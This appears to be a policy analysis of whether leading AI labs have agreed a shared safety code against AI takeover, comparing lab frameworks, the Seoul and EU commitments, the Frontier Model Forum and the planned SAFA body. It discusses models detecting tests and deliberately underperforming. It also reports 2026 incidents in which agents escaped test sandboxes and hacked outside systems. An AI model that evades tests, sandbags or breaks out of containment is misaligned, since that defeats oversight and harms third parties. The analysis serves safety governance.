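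| Outside checks | Yearly review of compliance, and review of some risk reports | "May" consult experts | Involves outsiders where required or appropriate | Involves outsiders where appropriate | Outside evaluation of security |
| Amendments | Board approves, changes published by the effective date | Legal team oversees, material changes published within 30 days | Reviewed at least yearly by internal bodies | Reviewed at least yearly, two executives confirm | Reviewed periodically |

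All five labs now treat loss of control or misalignment as a risk they have to manage, though Meta added it only in April 2026. This is some evidence that a shared code could mention takeover without deterring any of them from signing, but the law explains part of the similarity. OpenAI wrote its newer framework to satisfy California's law and the EU's Code of Practice, and xAI takes its terminology from the EU code.

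The labs don't take **misalignment** equally seriously, though. xAI describes loss-of-control scenarios as "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and relies partly on its existing precautions against malicious users. Google DeepMind acts earlier, beginning regular assessments once a model understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". OpenAI has three tiers for loss of control but calls them exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement.

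Meta takes the unusual approach of checking whether it is about to lose the ability to evaluate a model before deployment or the ability to monitor it afterwards. Both abilities would help prevent nearly all the catastrophes that an uncontrolled AI might cause. Meta doesn't try to list those catastrophes, since many of them are hard to foresee. A shared code could use the same approach, because labs that disagree about how a takeover would happen might still agree that they need to know what their models are doing.

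On **internal use**, the labs differ mainly in whether they check a model before or after staff start using it. Google DeepMind requires prior approval only for high-risk uses of models that have reached a relevant threshold. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, which is a long time if the model is helping to train its successor. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers had a similar worry about OpenAI and recommended that it evaluate these risks before broad internal use.

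The labs are furthest apart on **halting**. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready for the next level of ability. In February 2026, Anthropic made that commitment conditional. It now promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Otherwise, it would "strongly consider" pausing.

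Google DeepMind mainly restricts release and high-risk internal use, and development can continue at every threshold if the company considers its security adequate. Meta has changed its instruction for the most dangerous models from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations", but the change is mostly one of emphasis. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* required a stop only if Meta couldn't mitigate the risk, and the new text still forbids further development until safeguards work. The Future of Life Institute nevertheless lists Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as labs that have weakened or dropped pledges to pause.

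xAI says it will continue developing a model only if the risk is acceptable. On paper, this is one of the strictest rules, but xAI decides what is acceptable and doesn't specify a level of loss-of-control risk that would be too high. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave xAI's safety framework a D, compared with a B- for Anthropic's. They complained that xAI had no procedure linking test results to decisions about release. The reviewers stopped collecting evidence four weeks before the latest version of the framework took effect, but that version does little to address their complaint.

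Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, but only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. At present it would have to gather that evidence from outside those companies, but a shared code with common audits could provide it. Google DeepMind likewise regards some of its precautions as effective only if all the relevant companies take them. Both labs have therefore described stricter rules that they might follow if others did too.

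### Why passing a test proves little

Most of these clauses rely on tests, and a capable model may be able to detect when it is being tested. Test scenarios tend to be tidier than real work, and the model's training data may include descriptions of similar tests. xAI is still trying to build more natural test environments to observe realistic behaviour.

The labs' 2026 frameworks treat misleading test results as a practical problem. Anthropic declines to guarantee that it can keep meeting its own recommendations on misalignment, partly because AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing". OpenAI's lowest loss-of-control tier covers models that can work out, when prompted, that they are being tested and can subtly underperform when told to. Models in the next tier can reliably evade detection across various evaluation methods. One way Meta says it could lose control is if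 a model's behaviour in tests consistently fails to predict its behaviour in use.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has dangerous aims. Suppose also that a harmless model passes a behaviour test 95% of the time, while a dangerous one that can't recognise the test passes 10% of the time. A pass is then very reassuring, because it lowers the chance that the model is dangerous from 10% to about 1.2%.

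Now suppose that a dangerous model recognises the test in 80% of cases and always behaves well when it does. It will pass 82% of the time, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only from 10% to about 8.8%. A failure is more informative, because it raises the chance to about 29%. So a code should treat a failed test as a reason to act, but should not treat a pass as enough to show that a model is safe.

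Hidden abilities are somewhat easier to uncover than hidden aims. A lab can train the model further on the relevant kind of task, remove its safeguards, give it better tools, and see whether its score jumps. Meta already does some of this, and also keeps certain tests away from the teams that train its models. There is no equally direct way to find out what a model would do if it thought nobody was watching. Researchers can look for clues in its internal workings, and Anthropic plans to use such evidence to check its testing methods. Some of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers objected that "detection is not prevention".

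Another option is to rely on facts that are harder for a model to fake. To judge whether AI has accelerated its research, Google DeepMind may look at how fast the research is going as well as test scores. But such evidence arrives late, because by the time a company is sure that progress has sped up, the faster progress has already produced new models.

A code could also place the burden of proof on the lab. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. The company didn't wait for proof that Astra had them. A similar rule for loss of control would treat a model as dangerous until the lab had good evidence that it wasn't. This would be expensive for labs and produce false alarms, but it would not reward a model for hiding what it can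 do.

Even then, AIs may increasingly assess the evidence. Anthropic expects that once models can automate research, they may also do much of the analysis behind risk assessments, and that people will have to consider whether the models have manipulated it. An auditor who used the same model to read the logs would have the same problem.

### A sample clause

A clause that could survive these difficulties needs a trigger, a measurement, a duty and a verifier. Here is one for automated AI research, with invented numbers:

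> Before anyone outside the test team uses a new model, and every three months afterwards, the external auditor shall give it 100 unpublished AI research tasks that would each take an experienced engineer at least a week. The model shall have the best tools and the largest computing budget that the signatory's own staff give it. If it completes 50 or more tasks, or the auditor cannot rule out that it deliberately underperformed, the signatory shall not use it for unsupervised research or start training a more capable model. Both restrictions end when the auditor confirms in writing that the signatory's monitoring caught at least 95 of 100 staged acts of sabotage. The auditor shall report each result to all signatories within seven days.

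The duty applies once a model has completed 50 tasks, or once there is reasonable suspicion that it could have. The measurement covers both the tasks and the test conditions, because a model with poor tools can look less capable than it is. The duty limits specific activities and has a definite end. Someone other than the lab does the verification, and the other signatories learn the result.

A few softer words in any of these places would leave the clause almost empty, and the labs' own documents contain examples.

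If the **trigger** were that the model "substantially accelerates" research, a lab whose research had become 50% faster could decide that this wasn't substantial, and nobody could prove it wrong. Google DeepMind uses nearly this wording for one of its thresholds, without a figure.

Or if the **measurement** were "appropriate evaluations", the lab could choose tasks that its model is bad at, or give it too little computing power to finish them. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* makes a related objection to OpenAI's threshold, which depends on how quickly one generation of models improves on the last but doesn't define a generational improvement.

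The **duty** would mean little if the lab only had to do what was practical. Meta promises tighter control of access to a model's weights at both its high and critical risk levels, but only the promise for the critical level, where the danger is greatest, is qualified with "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". A duty can also be too vague about how well a safeguard has to work. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's sections on safeguards don't specify what level of assurance the safeguards should provide, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

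Without an independent **verifier**, a lab would judge its own compliance. OpenAI says it "may solicit" input from outside experts, so it could keep that commitment without consulting any. The analysis *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* finds that Google DeepMind still relies on internal judgment, with limited external accountability.

The sample clause has weaknesses. Just confirming that the tasks take a week each would take one engineer about two years, or a hundred engineers a week. The tasks might leak into training data after a few rounds of testing. A very cautious auditor might never be able to rule out that a model had deliberately underperformed, in which case the clause would block every new model. The signatories would have to agree on what evidence is enough, for example that further training on similar tasks had failed to raise the model's score.

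### How precise should the rules be?

Anthropic's experience is the best argument against detailed rules, because the changelog of its policy shows that several didn't last. The policy's first version had a threshold for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, which is about as close to a takeover clause as any lab has come. A year later Anthropic reduced it to a "checkpoint" for further evaluation, having concluded that the abilities it originally had in mind didn't require stronger safeguards. It also dropped a fixed safety margin between tests and a rule about how much computation to spend drawing out a model's abilities, because methods like these can become outdated. In 2026 it revised the definition of automated research twice in about three months.

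Anthropic now considers fixed lists of controls for future models "overly rigid". It prefers to require that a developer make a strong argument for safety, without prescribing how. This approach can accommodate new kinds of models and evidence. It also avoids the danger that a lab satisfies every item on a list but misses a risk that the list's writers didn't foresee.

An argument that seems strong to the company making it may not convince anyone else. Anthropic acknowledges this and thinks independent bodies should eventually judge such arguments. The Future of Life Institute wants the labs to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones, since outsiders can't hold a company to a standard that only the company can interpret. Measurable thresholds matter more in a shared code than in a lab's own policy, because a lab that interprets a shared code generously not only misleads the public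 but also gains an advantage over competitors that interpret it strictly. Those competitors will soon become less strict too.

The two approaches suit different parts of a code. The duties, the deadlines and the auditor's powers don't depend much on the state of the technology, so the labs could fix them precisely from the start. The tests and pass marks will become outdated, so they belong in an annex that the auditor can update on a regular schedule, but weakening them should require a vote. Some labs might refuse to sign because this would give the auditor a lot of power.

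The order in which clauses are adopted also matters. The Institute for Security and Technology expects the missing methods and assessors to take several years to build. If every duty in a code depended on a measurement of loss of control, the code would have no effect until such a measurement existed. But labs can record what their models do internally, secure the models' weights and report escapes to the other signatories without any scientific breakthrough. Four leading labs would satisfy the strict reading of the forecast question if they promised one another to do these things and gave loss of control as a reason, even without the hardest clauses.

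## What had the labs agreed before 2026?

By the end of 2025, leading US labs had accepted three common sets of safety commitments, from the White House, an international summit in Seoul and the European Union. Several of them had also founded an industry body and signed an agreement to share information through it. This amounts to a shared safety code on the loose reading of the question but not on the strict one, because the labs did not promise one another specific precautions against loss of control in any of these texts.

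### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, the Biden administration announced that seven companies had made voluntary commitments on AI safety. *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, a copy of the announcement in the AI policy archive AGORA, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI are clearly leading labs, so enough leading labs took part, whether or not the other three count as leading.

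The full text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (White House, 2023), contains eight commitments. The companies promised to search their models for dangerous abilities and flaws, with outside help, and to work towards sharing information about risks. They would protect the weights of unreleased models and reward outsiders who reported problems. They would develop ways to mark AI-generated images and sound, publish reports on what their models could do, and prioritise research on harms such as bias. The eighth, which isn't really a safety measure, was to use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

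The text doesn't mention loss of control. The closest it comes is a list of topics for testing, which includes whether a model can copy itself and whether it can control physical systems. A model that could copy itself would be harder to shut down, so testing for this ability is a sensible precaution against takeover. But the companies promised only to give these topics "significant attention", and didn't say what they would do if tests showed that a model had one of these abilities.

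The scope was narrow too. The promise to test covered only major public releases, so a lab could use a model internally without testing it first. The commitments about particular models applied only to those more powerful than the "current industry frontier", which the text illustrated with examples including GPT-4 and Claude 2. This covered every later flagship model if "current" meant July 2023, but if the frontier moved as the industry advanced, a lab whose models never surpassed the best existing model would not have had to test any of them.

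*White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (Associated Press, 2023) pointed out that the commitments didn't specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House presented them as a first step towards binding rules, and the companies intended them to last only until regulations on the same issues took effect.

On a strict reading of the question, these promises don't count as a shared safety code to prevent AI takeover, because the companies made them to the government and the public rather than to each other, and most of the measures are vague. They barely count on a loose reading, and only because of a couple of lines in a list of test topics.

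The date of the forecast question is a reason to doubt even that. Mathers and colleagues published their list in December 2023, five months after the White House announcement. If they had thought the White House commitments counted, they would have had little reason to ask whether labs would agree on a code by 2025, since the answer would already have been yes. They may have drafted the question earlier or not made the connection, but the timing suggests that they wanted something more than those commitments.

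### The Frontier Model Forum

As part of the second commitment, the companies promised to establish or join a forum where they could "develop, advance, and adopt shared standards" for frontier AI safety. Such standards would be something like a shared safety code. Five days after the White House announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum.

The founders' joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, says the new body would support safety research, identify best practices, and help companies and governments share information. One of the research areas is scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people to supervise AI systems whose work they can't easily check. The announcement mentions human control only in a quotation from Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who said that companies have a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

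This announcement does not qualify under either reading. The founders agreed to build an organisation with a charter, funding and an advisory board, but they accepted no rules about how they would develop their own models. A lab could have released a dangerous model without breaking any promise in the text. It is also doubtful whether enough leading labs took part, because only three of the four founders clearly count as leading labs, and the fourth, Microsoft, probably does.

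The Frontier Model Forum gave the labs a place to write a shared code, especially after Amazon and Meta joined (on 20 May 2024, according to the Forum). *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (Meserole, 2026), a statement to Congress by the Forum's executive director, says the Forum has allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluations. But before 2026, its members' most substantial agreement was about sharing information, which is only one part of what a code against takeover would need.

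### The Seoul commitments

The day after Amazon and Meta joined the Forum, 16 companies accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit hosted by South Korea and the UK. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text and lists the original signatories. The commitments were the only agreement before 2026 that all five clearly leading labs joined: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Amazon, Microsoft and Inflection also signed, and the UK government added more companies to the list in February 2025.

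The commitments went well beyond those of 2023. Each company promised to assess the risks of its frontier models throughout their development and use. It would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate precautions, and explain those precautions. It would continue developing a model, or deploy it, only if it judged that the remaining risk was below the thresholds. If no precautions could keep the risk below them, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

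This is the strongest promise in any of the texts Meta has signed. The word "develop" matters most, because without it a lab could keep a dangerous model for its own use and still claim to have honored the promise.

Each company sets its own thresholds. Suppose one lab considers the risk intolerable once a model can do a week of research without supervision, while another waits until a model can replace its whole research staff. If both then build models that can work alone for a month, and neither has adequate safeguards, the first lab has to stop and the second can continue, although both are keeping the same promise. Companies are meant to seek advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including governments where appropriate, but nobody can reject a threshold for being too high. Companies may also change their approach if they explain the change publicly, and several have since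 weakened their pledges to pause.

The companies also had to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in France. This is partly why the labs' frameworks have so much in common, and it makes the similarity better evidence of an agreement than if the labs had merely copied each other.

The commitments refer to "severe risks" without naming loss of control, and they leave each company to give examples of situations that it would find intolerable. *Seoul AI Summit Spurs Safety Agreements*, a news report, says that 27 countries and the EU agreed at the summit to develop common risk thresholds, which might include a model's ability to evade human oversight. A company that signed the commitments that same week therefore had reason to expect that some people would take "severe risks" to include losing control of a model.

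Under the loose reading, the answer is yes, and more clearly so than for the White House commitments. The labs accepted a single official text with a rule about when to stop, and its scope plausibly covers takeover. Under the strict reading, the answer is still no, because the text doesn't mention loss of control, and a company that dropped out would be breaking its word to the public but not to the other signatories.

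### What the labs share with each other

The Forum's information-sharing agreement is different because the labs made it with each other. In March 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that all the Forum's members had signed: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Four of these were clearly leading labs, but xAI wasn't a member.

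The agreement covers three kinds of information. The first is weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks, tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The second is threats from people who want to steal or tamper with models. The third is "capabilities of concern", abilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum's examples are help with biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and model autonomy.

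*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief the Frontier Model Forum published in May 2026, adds that members may use information they receive from each other for only nine purposes, all related to safety or security. If OpenAI tells Google about a new jailbreak, for example, Google can use the information to test and strengthen its own safeguards, but not to make a more competitive product.

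These limits on use seem to be the firmest part of the agreement, and a lab that misused a competitor's information would apparently be breaking it. Sharing is voluntary. The Forum says the agreement "enables" members to share, and its public accounts mention no deadline for warning other members and no penalty for failing to warn them. A lab that never shared anything might therefore not be breaking the agreement.

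By February 2026, members of the Frontier Model Forum had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. They had also used their information-sharing agreement to develop guidance and test data for biology and cybersecurity prompts that could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. This work mainly helps prevent people from misusing models. The Forum didn't report any exchange about a model that had resisted its developer.

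Such a case might not even fit the categories. A lab that caught its own model trying to disable a monitor could perhaps report this as a weakness, but all the examples in that category involve attacks on the model by somebody else. It might also count as evidence of model autonomy, though that is an ability and the lab would be reporting a tendency. This gap matters because the Forum argues in its brief that near misses and early warning signs generally belong in voluntary channels like this one. It worries that companies would become less willing to discuss such events if they had to report every one to a regulator.

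Information also stays mostly within the group. The Forum planned to try sharing it with other frontier developers, but the May brief still described this as future work. Until it happens, xAI and the other labs can't warn each other through this channel.

On the loose reading, the agreement is another weak yes, because "model autonomy" plausibly covers some routes to takeover. On the strict reading it fails, because preventing loss of control isn't one of its stated purposes and the members haven't committed to any particular precaution when they develop or use a model. It does meet the hardest requirement, that the labs deal directly with each other.

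OpenAI and Anthropic went further that summer by running their own safety tests on models the other had already released, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed. Both published their results in August 2025. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini for traits including self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse and the ability to undermine oversight. It found that o3 behaved at least as well as its own models in most respects, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests.

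This exercise was more relevant to takeover than anything the Forum has reported sharing. It also showed that competitors could examine each other's models and publish unflattering results without falling out. But it involved only two labs, they tested models that were already on the market, and neither promised to do it again. It counts as a no on both readings of the question because it was a joint project, not a shared code.

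### The EU Code of Practice

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published on 10 July 2025, sets out how companies that offer such models in Europe can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. Nine months earlier, the European Commission had appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the experts' statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), is closely related to takeover.

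The chapter requires every signatory to assess four risks, even if the company considers them unlikely: loss of control, weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The EU defines loss of control broadly, including cases where people could later regain it. The chapter also lists possible causes of loss of control, including AI systems that seek power, deceive, copy themselves, resist changes to their goals, or build or improve other AI systems without human help.

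This list closely matches the usual argument for why AI might take over. A text only about faulty software would not include power-seeking and resistance to goal changes. The code therefore passes the last of the four tests more clearly than any earlier agreement.

A signatory must first write a safety framework that divides each of the four risks into measurable tiers, including at least one its model hasn't reached. It must also estimate when its models will exceed the highest tier they have reached so far. During development, it must run quick tests at points chosen in advance, such as after a certain amount of training. Before putting the model on the market, it must fully assess it, with enough time and computing power to find out what the model can do. Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 working days for most evaluations and require methods that reduce the chance of a model deliberately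 underperforming.

Independent outside evaluators must take part in the full assessment unless the model is no riskier than one that has already been through the process, or the company has searched properly and found no one qualified. In the second case, the company must account for the extra uncertainty but can still release the model.

Under the central rule, a signatory may continue to develop, sell or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, with a safety margin. If they aren't, or soon won't be, it must add safeguards and reassess the risks before proceeding. This resembles the promise made in Seoul, but the company must now justify its decision in a report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

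Some of the security measures are meant to protect against the model itself. The chapter's definition of insider threats includes AI models as well as disgruntled employees, and signatories have to isolate models so that the models can't easily copy themselves out of the company. If a model's weights get out, whether a thief or the model itself took them, the company must report it within five days of learning that its model was involved. The deadline is also five days for other serious cybersecurity breaches, and two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

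Two weaknesses stand out compared with the clauses that a code against takeover would need. First, each company still decides how much risk is acceptable, though it must explain its criteria to a regulator who can question them. Second, the full assessment is tied mainly to putting a model on the market. A model that a lab uses only for its own research might get little more than the quick tests, although the rule about acceptable risk also covers development and use.

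### Who signed, and what the Commission can do

*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists 21 companies that have signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in other ways that it complies with the law on transparency and copyright. The Commission asked companies already offering models to sign before August 2025, and all seven companies named here had signed by the start of that month.

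Meta announced in July 2025 that it wouldn't sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the AI Act. Nvidia isn't on the list of signatories either.

Because Meta did not sign, the count depends on xAI. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI make four clearly leading labs. Without xAI there would be three, and a yes would require Amazon or Microsoft to count as the fourth, which is probable but not certain. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, not those on copyright and transparency, but that is the only chapter that matters for this question.

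The European Commission says the signed form should come from somebody with enough authority to bind the company, such as a senior executive. That makes signing more official than endorsing an open letter.

At first, though, signing had few consequences. The AI Act's duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission promised that for the first year it would assume good faith and not treat signatories as having broken the code if they hadn't yet carried out all of it. A lab that was slow to introduce the required tests in 2025 would therefore have got advice rather than a penalty.

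Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information and access to models, order recalls and impose fines, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* explains. The AI Act limits these fines to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers apply to violations of the AI Act, which also binds Meta. Signing the code mainly changes how a company shows that it complies. The European Commission focuses on whether signatories are following the code, according to its *General FAQ*. A company that hasn't signed has to explain how its own measures compare with the code's, and the law firm Bristows notes that it may get more requests for information and access. Samwald and colleagues say that following the code isn't conclusive evidence that a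 company is complying with the law.

### Does a European code count?

At least four leading US labs have signed an official text that explicitly aims to prevent loss of control over AI. They signed it under a foreign authority and made no promises to each other. The hardest question about the 2025 deadline is whether this counts as agreeing on a safety code.

The wording of the forecast gives some support for a yes. It specifies US labs but doesn't require the code to be American. Mathers and colleagues specified a "US" standards organisation in a neighbouring question, so they presumably would have specified a US code here if they had meant one. And if "agree" means only common acceptance of a text, as their playbook question suggests, a signature should be more than enough.

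The code also connects the labs to each other, although they made no promises to one another. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories, which is meant to help ensure that everyone applies the text in the same way. Many of the duties also require methods that are at least "state of the art", which Samwald and colleagues define as the forefront of research, governance and technology. If Anthropic developed a much better test for deception and published it, Google and OpenAI might have to improve their own tests to keep up.

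The case for answering no starts with the law having come first. Suppose a city required restaurants to keep their kitchens clean and published a guide to passing the inspection, and four rival restaurants signed up to the guide because doing so made inspections easier. It would be odd to report that the four had agreed on a hygiene code, because each decided separately how to deal with the city and would probably have made the same decision if the other three had closed.

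The labs could similarly sign the code or comply with the same law with more paperwork and less certainty. Their signatures show that they found the code tolerable, but a forecaster can't infer from them that the labs would restrain themselves if their competitors did the same, which matters most for predicting cooperation. Samwald and colleagues do encourage cooperation, such as sharing test methods, but in the introductory principles rather than the ten commitments.

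A lab could also avoid the code by keeping its most dangerous model out of Europe or using it only internally, because the code's legal force comes from the European market. The signatories made no promise to the other labs that would cover such a model.

The Commission's new powers strengthen both arguments. The text is more like a code now that a company can be caught and punished, but less like an agreement, because companies that face billions in fines aren't free to ignore the underlying duties.

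On the strict reading, the answer is no, but only because the labs made their promises to a government rather than to each other. The code does contain specific measures and name loss of control. The answer would become yes if four of the American signatories wrote a one-page letter promising each other to follow the chapter for all their models, including those they never sell in Europe. On the loose reading, which allows promises to a government, the code is the clearest yes of all the texts before 2026.

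### The verdict for 2025

The table lists the agreements in order. The third column counts only the five labs that are clearly leading.

| Agreement | Date | Clearly leading labs | What it says about loss of control | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments | July 2023 | 4 | Lists self-replication as a topic for tests | Weak yes | No |
| Founding of the Frontier Model Forum | July 2023 | 3 | Nothing in the common text | No | No |
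| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | 5 | Covers "severe risks" without naming it | Yes | No |
| Forum's information-sharing agreement | March 2025 | 4 | Gives model autonomy as an example | Weak yes | No |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's joint evaluation | August 2025 | 2 | Some tests were relevant to it | No | No |
| EU code, safety and security chapter | July to August 2025 | 4 | Defines it and requires measures against it | Yes | No |

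If "by 2025" means by 1 January 2025, only the first three agreements count. The answer is then yes on the loose reading, because of the Seoul agreement, and no on the strict reading. If it means by 31 December 2025, the answers are the same, but the yes no longer depends on guessing what "severe risks" included.

During 2025, the labs came closer to a strict yes than any single row of the table shows. By August, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had an agreement with each other about safety information, and had separately accepted specific measures against loss of control. They fell short only because the agreement and the measures were in different documents.

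A judge who had to give a single answer, without being told which reading to use, would probably say no for the start of 2025 (perhaps 65%). The best candidate then was a voluntary text that never mentioned the risk in question, and a similar text in 2023 had apparently not satisfied the authors. For the end of the year, the judge would probably say yes (perhaps 60%), because four leading labs had by then formally signed a detailed code that did mention the risk. The main reason the judge might still say no is that labs that "agree" a code could be expected to have agreed it with each other.

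## What did the labs agree in the autumn of 2026?

On 29 September 2026, six American companies, including all five that clearly count as leading labs, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised to monitor their models, bring in external auditors and have independent directors oversee the results. Five days earlier, news had come out that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning an industry body, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to write more detailed rules. The accord meets the loose reading of the forecast question but not the strict one. SAFA doesn't meet either reading yet, but it is more likely than the accord to lead to an agreement that meets the strict one.

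### Models that broke out of their tests

Labs usually test whether a model can hack by giving it practice targets in a closed-off computer environment. In 2026, several models got out of these environments and into real systems. OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a safety test, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by the technology news site The Information. Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test and entered other organisations' systems without permission, as Mascellino (2026) recounts in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Meta also disclosed an incident. In September, Nextgov reported that OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and had tried to hack an Education Department website.

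In these incidents, as in most takeover scenarios, the models did things their developers hadn't intended, and did them outside the place where the developers had meant to keep them. But none of the incidents was a takeover, and they needn't mean that the models wanted power. A model told to get past a system's defences may not distinguish between a practice target and a real one.

The incidents also made it harder for the labs to argue that their existing precautions were enough. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the accord that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

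By then, the heads of two labs were publicly asking for restraint. In September, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for labs to coordinate on testing and auditing. 李 reported in mid-September that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had named loss of control and monopoly as the two worst things that could come of AI. On 23 September, Altman told the UN Security Council that OpenAI would slow down, and he asked for national and international standards (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*).

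### From a federal body to a private one

Before these appeals, on 14 July, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States lead the creation of a standards body, as 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026) reports. He wanted it modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers, rather than set up as a new federal agency.

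Brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong to FINRA, a private body, so they can't leave over a rule they dislike and carry on trading, as they could with a trade association. FINRA can fine them or bar them from the business. The SEC, a government agency, supervises FINRA.

The three labs first wanted something similar for AI, with federal oversight, and for a while the White House seemed willing. It considered a body run jointly by government and industry, and officials drafted an executive order, which then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had both questioned the need for new AI regulation, while Stan attributes it to a lack of support inside the administration. Both could be right, since objections from two such powerful companies would have given doubtful officials a reason to hold back. Zuckerberg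 also reportedly advised President Trump against a standards body (Gold 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved. It wasn't pushing for new AI rules of its own, and Congress was making slow progress ahead of the November elections.

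Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three were working on one, as reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by the end of the year or early in 2027.

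SAFA was easier to start without the government, because the labs no longer needed an executive order that Meta and Nvidia could help block. But SAFA also lacks the mandatory membership that makes FINRA effective. Unless a law or a large customer requires membership, a lab that dislikes a SAFA standard can leave or refuse to join.

### What SAFA would do

SAFA's planned work has four parts, according to 李.

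It would support outside testing of models before deployment. It would also write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, which could fill a gap in the Frontier Model Forum's voluntary information-sharing agreement.

SAFA would also turn the labs' earlier voluntary promises into practical standards. Under the Seoul commitments, for example, each company sets its own threshold for stopping. If SAFA wrote a common threshold and its members accepted it, they would all have to stop at the same point. Nobody has reported that SAFA plans to do this, though.

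Finally, SAFA would accredit auditors. At present a lab can hire anyone it likes and call the result an independent audit.

The working group hasn't decided on SAFA's other powers, and is still discussing whether it should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, already does some of this testing, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up with increasingly complex models. They want to add further tests to CAISI's, and haven't settled how the two bodies would divide the work. If SAFA ran its own tests, it wouldn't have to rely on the labs' descriptions of their models. But the labs would presumably be paying for it, and SAFA would lack the government supervisor that FINRA's model uses to deal with that problem.

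It is also unclear what SAFA could do to a member that broke the rules. Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

Membership is the most contentious matter. SAFA would define which models need evaluation. The working group doesn't expect Meta or many developers of open models (whose weights anyone can download) to be in the first round, but their models could fall under the standards later if they became capable enough. A private body probably couldn't impose its standards on a company that never joined. But if insurers, government departments or large customers insisted on models that met SAFA's standards, every developer would have to follow them, including those that had no say in writing them.

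This is why some people in the industry fear that SAFA could become a barrier to competitors, especially open-model developers. Suppose SAFA required an outside test costing $2 million before release. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training could easily afford it, but the test might cost a small developer more than the model did. Other rules, such as a requirement to monitor how a model is used, could be impossible for open-model developers to meet, because they can't see what a model does once somebody runs it on their own computers.

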